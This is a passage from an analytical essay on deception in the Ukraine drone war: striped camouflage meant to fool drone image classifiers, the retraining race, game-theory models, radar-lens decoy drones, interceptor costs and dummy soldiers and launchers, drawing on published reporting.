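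Both could still be right. Humphreys was describing a classifier never trained on stripes, while Kolesnyk was describing whether his regiment can destroy the trucks with whatever combination of cameras, software and pilots it uses. Humphreys also accepts that people still do most of the work. In July, his laboratory wrote in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) that remote operators still flew battlefield drones, and it expected such tricks to become common as AI took on more of the job.

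The analysts who spoke to France 24 fall between these positions. Marijan agreed with Humphreys that the pattern could disrupt recognition, but only if the drone relied on visible light. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected Ukraine to update its software once it had encountered enough of the trucks. One of the Russian bloggers doubted the paint would affect modern software but thought the only way to find out was in combat.

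No published figures appear to compare how often drones find or hit striped and plain trucks in combat. There are also no public results from retraining the software, or public reports that Russia has abandoned the paint. A video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint sometimes fails, and a truck that the software misses leaves no video of a strike.

Either army could easily test this directly by painting stripes on some of its own trucks, flying a drone over striped and plain ones, and counting how many of each the software finds. If stripes cut the share found from 80 to 30 percent, about a dozen independent trials with each kind of truck would probably reveal the difference. The testers would need about 290 trials with each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent by the usual statistical standard. Armies may well have run such tests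 and kept the results secret.

### Retraining and the risk to civilians

Even Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026), he says developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the painter could change the design and force them to retrain it again. Developers may be able to avoid waiting for new photographs by digitally adding stripes to pictures of trucks they already have, though the edited pictures may not match real paint in mud and poor light.

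The value of the paint depends on which side is faster. Suppose a new pattern works for L days before the developers update the network, and the painter then needs R days to notice and repaint the trucks. The paint works for a share

L / (L + R)

of the time. If repainting takes 14 days and an update takes Moore's six months, the share is 93 percent. In the same CSIS discussion, the moderator, Gregory Allen, cited Kateryna Bondar's view that models for the war in Ukraine need to change every week because Russian tactics do. With weekly updates, the share falls to 33 percent. The calculation assumes that every new pattern fools the network, which becomes less likely as the network sees more of them.

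Fast retraining is also risky. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Newdick suggested that Ukraine could train drones to look for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield would look like them. That may be true near the front, but it is less convincing on a highway 100 kilometers behind it, where civilians also drive.

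Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use such a road each day. Five are striped military trucks, and 30 are civilian vehicles with bold stripes, such as delivery vans and road-repair trucks. If the retrained network has learned little more than "stripes mean military" and flags 90 percent of both groups, it produces 4.5 correct alarms and 27 false ones on average, so six in seven alarms are for civilian vehicles. If it has also learned to check for the shape of an army truck, and still flags 90 percent of the military trucks but only 2 percent of the striped civilian vehicles, 88 percent of its alarms are correct. Both versions find the same number of military trucks, so a test that used only pictures of those trucks would not reveal the difference.

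An operator who must authorize each strike can reject the false alarms, but this is harder when supervising several drones with a few seconds for each decision. Drones that strike without authorization don't have this check.

### A game of paint and retraining

A small game can show how the two sides might respond to each other. The painter chooses whether a truck is plain or striped. The recognizer's owner chooses whether a drone carries the original network or one retrained on stripes. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of trucks the software finds in each case. The owner wants a high percentage and the painter wants a low one.

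| | Original network | Stripe-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 80 | 60 |
| Striped truck | 30 | 90 |

The example assumes that a drone's small computer limits the size of the network and that hard training on stripes has made the network depend on them. The stripe-trained network is therefore worse at finding plain trucks.

At first, the owner has not foreseen the stripes, so the owner's perceptual game contains only the top-left cell. The owner expects to find 80 percent of the trucks but finds only 30 percent of the striped ones. The drone's output does not reveal the mistake, and the owner may conclude that fewer trucks are on the road. In reality, Ukrainian officers probably passed through this stage quickly, because Russian bloggers themselves published the photographs.

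Once the owner knows about the stripes, the hypergame moves to a higher level, but the drones still carry the original network. Until a retrained one is ready, the owner can only assign more people to watch the video, use thermal cameras, or lower the confidence threshold and accept more false alarms. The painter's best choice is still to stripe every truck.

Once the retrained network arrives, the owner can choose either column of the table. If every truck is still striped, the software now finds 90 percent of them, more than it found before the trucks were painted, because stripes have become a mark of a military vehicle. The painter would then do better with plain trucks. But if all the trucks were plain, the owner would return to the original network, and the painter would do better with stripes again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the equilibrium must be mixed.

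Let s be the share of trucks that the painter stripes. The owner is indifferent between the two networks when

80(1 − s) + 30s = 60(1 − s) + 90s,

which gives s = 1/4. Let q be the share of drones that carry the stripe-trained network. The painter is indifferent between plain and striped trucks when

80(1 − q) + 60q = 30(1 − q) + 90q,

which gives q = 5/8. The painter therefore stripes one truck in four, the owner puts the new network on five drones in eight, and the software finds 67.5 percent of the trucks, whether they are striped or plain.

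So in this example stripes remain useful after retraining, even for trucks that don't have them, because the owner has to allow for striped trucks by using a network that is worse at finding plain ones. If the retrained network still found 80 percent of plain trucks, the owner would put it on every drone and the painter would give up stripes.

Suppose the owner counts the risk to civilians from false alarms as a loss of 10 points whenever a drone carries the stripe-trained network. That network is then worth using only if a larger share of trucks is striped, so the painter can stripe 37.5 percent of trucks instead of 25. The software still finds 67.5 percent of all trucks, but the false alarms leave the owner worse off.

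The painter can also vary the pattern. Suppose the owner can train a network on stripes or on swirls but not on both, and each specialized network finds 90 percent of the trucks with its own pattern, 30 percent of those with the other and 60 percent of plain ones. The painter can then paint every truck, half with stripes and half with swirls, and the software finds only 60 percent of them. With n equally good patterns, where n is at least 2, it finds

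30 + 60/n

percent, which is 50 percent for three patterns and 40 percent for six. The photographs already show two designs, and the Brave1 spokesperson said that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" while Ukrainian developers adapted. This fits the model, but it also fits soldiers painting trucks however they like.

Varying the patterns helps only if the network must learn each one separately. Developers could instead train it on trucks covered in thousands of random designs, so that it learns to rely on shape much more than paint. Newdick considers it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. If this training worked, new designs would no longer fool the software, and the paint would only make the trucks easier for people to see.

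## Decoy drones and dummy soldiers, 2024–2026

The striped trucks are an attempt at hiding, but in the air Russia relies more on showing. Since 2024 it has sent thousands of unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside armed Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds as the Geran and that usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives. The Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target*, published in November 2024, dates the plan for the decoys to late 2022. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the reporters that the aim was to leave the enemy in "complete uncertainty" about whether a drone was a weapon or a foam toy.

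Russia uses two main decoys, the Gerbera and the Parodiya. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, the Gerbera is a plywood and foam drone that imitates the Shahed (Perepechko, *Russian fake drones “Gerbers” have foreign parts*). The same agency describes the Parodiya as much smaller and cheaper than the Shahed, with no warhead (Glavnoe, *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics*, 2024). Both carry a Luneburg lens, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) by Édouard Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk.

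A Luneburg lens is a ball of layered material that bends incoming radar waves to a point on its far side, where a metal patch sends them back the way they came. For an ideal lens of radius R and a radar of wavelength λ, the strength of the echo, expressed as an area, is

σ = 4π³R⁴/λ².

A lens 10 centimeters across would give a radar with a 3-centimeter wavelength an echo of 0.86 square meters, about the same as the echo from a metal ball a meter wide. Doubling the lens's width makes the echo 16 times as strong, so a small drone can look like a large one at little cost.

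Yurii Ihnat, spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, told the Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. A soldier who shoots down drones said his unit learned what was inside a drone only after it fell.

### How many decoys, and at what price

In November 2024, sources told the Associated Press that more than half of the drones Russia was launching at Ukraine were decoys. Ihnat put the share at half in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*) and at about 40 percent that October (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 3,065 strike drones among the 5,131 launched that December, so 40 percent were not strike drones.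 The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that co-publishes a monthly monitor of the air war, puts decoys at 38 percent for the same month.

Later figures are harder to compare because sources seem to classify the Gerbera differently. In December the monitor listed most decoys as Gerberas. For March 2026, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports 6,462 drones, of which 63 percent were "Shahed or Gerbera" and the rest decoys. An open-source analyst cited in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) estimated the decoy share at 30 to 40 percent for May.

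None of the published prices is official. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed attack drone at $50,000 to $70,000. It also reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. Decoys would make up 45 percent of those drones and, at the middle of the price ranges, 3 percent of the total cost. Maurin gives a looser limit of $10,000 per decoy. He prices the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500, and Western surface-to-air missiles at several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

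### A pooling equilibrium without a false picture

A raid of this kind is close to a textbook case of pooling. The sender's type is armed or unarmed, the signal is the radar echo, and the receiver fires or holds fire. A decoy without a lens would draw less fire, so Russia keeps the lens. An armed drone gains nothing from a different echo as long as the defenders fire at everything. The defenders see the same echo from both types, so they must treat all the drones alike.

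The equilibrium also depends on what crews would do about a drone whose echo fit neither type. Crews can't use Bayes' rule to estimate whether it is armed, because no such drone appears in equilibrium. If they assumed it was harmless, Russia could start putting warheads in drones of that sort, so they have to assume it is armed.

Unlike the French in 1940 or the Germans in 1944, the Ukrainians know how Russia is trying to deceive them. Their own spokesman announces the share of decoys, and inspecting wrecks exposes more of them. Even so, Russia has kept including decoys in its raids for two years. This fits the Tularosa result, in which warning attackers that decoys might exist did not help them tell which machines were real.

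### Cheap interceptors and expensive missiles

Shooting is worthwhile only if the share of real targets, r, is above the engagement threshold c/V, where c is the cost of a shot and V is the average damage an armed drone would do if nobody stopped it. V is the hardest number to find, so the next table gives c/r, the value V must exceed to justify a shot. The two missile prices are examples from within Maurin's range, and each shot is assumed to hit.

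| Interceptor | Half the drones armed (February 2025) | 60 percent armed (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sting, $2,500 | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| Missile, $500,000 | $1 million | $830,000 |
| Missile, $3 million | $6 million | $5 million |

Russia's spending gives a rough estimate of V. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine intercepted 90 percent of drones in June 2026 and 87 percent in July. If a Shahed costs $50,000 and one in ten gets through, each drone that gets through must be worth about $500,000 to Russia for the drones to pay for themselves through damage alone. Value to Russia is not the same as harm to Ukraine, and neither figure includes a price for human life. But V is almost certainly far above $5,000, even if crews need several Stings for each drone, and it may well be below the $5 million that would justify the most expensive missile in the table.

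With V at $1 million, Russia would need 399 decoys per armed drone before firing a Sting was no longer worth the cost. At $2,500 each, those decoys would cost almost $1 million, about as much as the damage the armed drone would do. One decoy per armed drone, the ratio Ihnat described in February 2025, is enough to make the $500,000 missile not worth firing. The $3 million missile isn't worth firing at a Shahed even without decoys.

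A missile's price can also understate what the defender loses by firing it. Welsch describes an acute shortage of interceptors for the American Patriot system and says that Ukraine stopped only 28 percent of ballistic missiles in July. A battery that fires a Patriot at a foam drone has one fewer for the next ballistic missile. Jamming an extra drone, by contrast, costs almost nothing. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim that electronic warfare can neutralize nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

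Cheap interceptors have taken away much of the decoys' financial advantage. A Sting interceptor costs about as much as a Gerbera decoy, whereas a $500,000 missile costs 200 times as much. By February 2026, interceptors were responsible for about 30 percent of the drones Ukraine destroyed, according to the Air Force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026).

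Decoys can still occupy crews and use up time. Suppose 60 armed drones and 40 decoys arrive together, and the defenders can launch only 80 interceptors before the drones reach their targets. If crews choose targets at random, 12 armed drones get through on average. Without the decoys, the defenders would have stopped all 60. The 40 decoys cost about $100,000. If the attacker had spent that on two more Shaheds instead, no drones would have gotten through. If the defenders could launch 100 interceptors, they would stop every armed drone despite the decoys.

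It is less clear how often crews fire at decoys. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Ukraine could not risk letting anything through. But after a raid of 140 drones in February 2025, the Air Force said it had shot down 85 and that 52 decoys had been lost in flight without doing harm (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian forces down 85 Russian drones, 52 lost from tracking*). If half the drones in the raid were decoys, as Ihnat said was usual that month, only about 18 of the 85 shot down were decoys. Crews may have found a way to prioritize armed drones, or many decoys may have crashed or flown where nobody could shoot at them. The Air Force may also have counted any drone that disappeared harmlessly as a decoy.

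### What better classification would change

The detector from the earlier example flags 80 percent of decoys and 10 percent of real targets. In the raid of 100 drones, it would leave 54 armed drones and 8 decoys unflagged, and flag 6 armed drones and 32 decoys. Its value depends on what the defenders are short of:

- With unlimited Stings, it changes nothing. A flagged drone still has a 16 percent chance of being armed, and the threshold is 0.25 percent.
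- With 80 Stings, crews can take the unflagged drones first and use the remaining 18 on flagged ones. About 3 armed drones then get past instead of 12.
- With $500,000 missiles, crews would fire only at the unflagged drones. They would save 38 missiles, worth $19 million, and let through 6 armed drones, which would do $6 million of damage.

These reports give no evidence that a detector this good is in service. A second radar at a different wavelength might help, since the echo of an ideal lens weakens with the square of the wavelength. The lens described above would return an echo 11 times weaker at 10 centimeters than at 3, and a Shahed's echo may not change in the same way. A camera on an interceptor could also help tell decoys from Shaheds by shape and size, at least for the small Parodiya.

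Speed already distinguishes some armed drones from decoys. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia's jet-powered drones fly at up to 600 kilometers an hour. A propeller-driven Gerbera cannot match that speed, so if Russia has no jet decoys, a contact moving that fast is armed. Jet drones also need decoys less because they are harder to intercept. Russia launched about 350 of them in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Ihnat put the October figure at more than 4,000.

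Ukraine stopped 77 percent of Russia's jet drones and 91 percent of its other drones in the week of November 22–28, according to General Staff figures in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The second figure may overstate Ukraine's success against armed drones because it includes decoys. *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (h.ua, 2026) lists 1,126 jets among just over 1,900 drones, which leaves about 780 others, of which about 70 got through. If half of the 780 were decoys and all 70 were armed, Ukraine stopped only 82 percent of the armed propeller drones, close to the 77 percent for jets.

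### Decoys with warheads

Russia has armed some Gerberas, so crews could not ignore them even if a camera could tell every Gerbera from every Shahed. Ihnat said in October 2025 that decoys, including the Gerbera, could carry explosives. In November 2026, Rushton reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had analyzed wreckage from a larger version, the Gerbera-2, which has a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers. The agency said that one with a warhead had turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in September. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes another decoy that carries a bomb.

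The share of Gerberas that are armed does not appear to be public, but even a small share would make them worth shooting down. Suppose an armed Gerbera does $500,000 of damage on average, half as much as a Shahed, since its warhead weighs half as much. A Sting is then worth firing at a Gerbera if more than 0.5 percent of them carry warheads. By arming slightly more than one in 200, Russia can make crews with Stings to spare shoot at all of them, however well their cameras recognize the model, because the warhead is hidden inside. Crews short of Stings would still shoot at the Shaheds first.

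Perepechko reports that even an unarmed Gerbera can locate air defenses and record hits by other drones, so shooting one down isn't a complete waste.

Russia has also added false weapons to armed drones. The first Shahed with a real R-60 air-to-air missile, which can threaten aircraft sent to shoot it down, appeared in late 2025. CSIS found that mock-ups followed within four months. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, says the mock-ups are meant to frighten off aircraft and attract interceptor crews, who will all want to destroy such an important target. If a helicopter crew stays away whenever the chance of a real missile is at least 10 percent, one real missile can protect nine drones with mock-ups from that crew. The mock-ups may also draw interceptor drones away from the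 rest of the raid.

### Mannequins and dummy launchers

The ground decoys reported in late 2026 are older in style. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported on November 9 that Russia had put mannequins in trenches. The article's summary suggests that AI systems could mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but it gives no case of this happening. It calls those systems Russian, presumably a slip for Ukrainian. Most drone pilots would see the mannequin on their screens first. Software with categories as coarse as those Kateryna Bondar described would have little basis for telling a well-made dummy from a soldier in an ordinary camera image. A thermal camera should be harder to fool unless the mannequin is heated, as the US Army's canvas tank was.

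The intended audience is clearer for a dummy Kozerog launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from December 2, 2026, says that Russian troops place such dummies in view to mislead human drone operators, while the real weapons stand nearby under much better camouflage. When Russian artillery fires, the operators search for the source and may find the dummy first. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described the same trick with a damaged tank, which Russian troops had disguised as the one that had just fired. The working tank was in a separate shelter.

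This combines showing with hiding, and it exploits the fact that the operators are right about something. A gun did fire, so they expect to find one, and a plausible gun gives them a reason to stop looking. The remedy is to treat an easy find as a clue. Suppose that three firing positions in ten have a dummy, that operators quickly spot something at 80 percent of those, and that they quickly spot the real weapon at only 10 percent of the others. The chance that a quick find came from a position with a dummy is then

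(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77 percent.

A recognizer would probably give an exposed dummy a high confidence score because its image is clear, but would tend to give a camouflaged gun a low score or none. A program that attacked the highest-scoring object first would attack the dummy rather than the gun.

The brigade published its video of the dummy. That warns other Ukrainian crews, but it also tells Russia that this dummy has failed.

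### Deceiving the whole chain

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides, including the speed at which it produces decisions, as well as the enemy commander. He wants armies to coordinate their deceptions from small units up to corps. He would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did and whether it gives the deceiver freedom to act.

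His own evidence comes from deceiving people. On January 5, 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench that his side was due to occupy the next day. Nobody at the post knew who held the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker there with a third, unarmed person and checking the trench. The Russians had been listening, and their reaction revealed that they held the position. In a signaling game, the receiver's action normally ends the round, but here it gave the sender the information he wanted.

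Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result." He also has a commercial interest, since he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signatures of military units. He expects a decoy to create a false picture or, at worst, to use up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity before the system rejects it. He accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognize a known fake.

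The claim about analysts' attention is more plausible than the one about the classifier's capacity. A single-pass recognizer such as YOLOv8 does about the same amount of computing on an image with ten dummies as on one with none. The extra work falls on the people who check the bounding boxes, or on the crews and interceptors that have to respond. The drone raids support this part of his argument, although they mostly overload radars, crews and ammunition supplies, not image recognition.

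The US Army is moving in a similar direction. In *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, Trevithick (2026) reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. That is a larger role than canvas tanks had in the units Blanks knew. It shows that Army planners expect deception by drones to be worthwhile, but it doesn't support Maurin's proposal about classifiers, because drones that draw fire or mislead a commander would justify the plan equally well.
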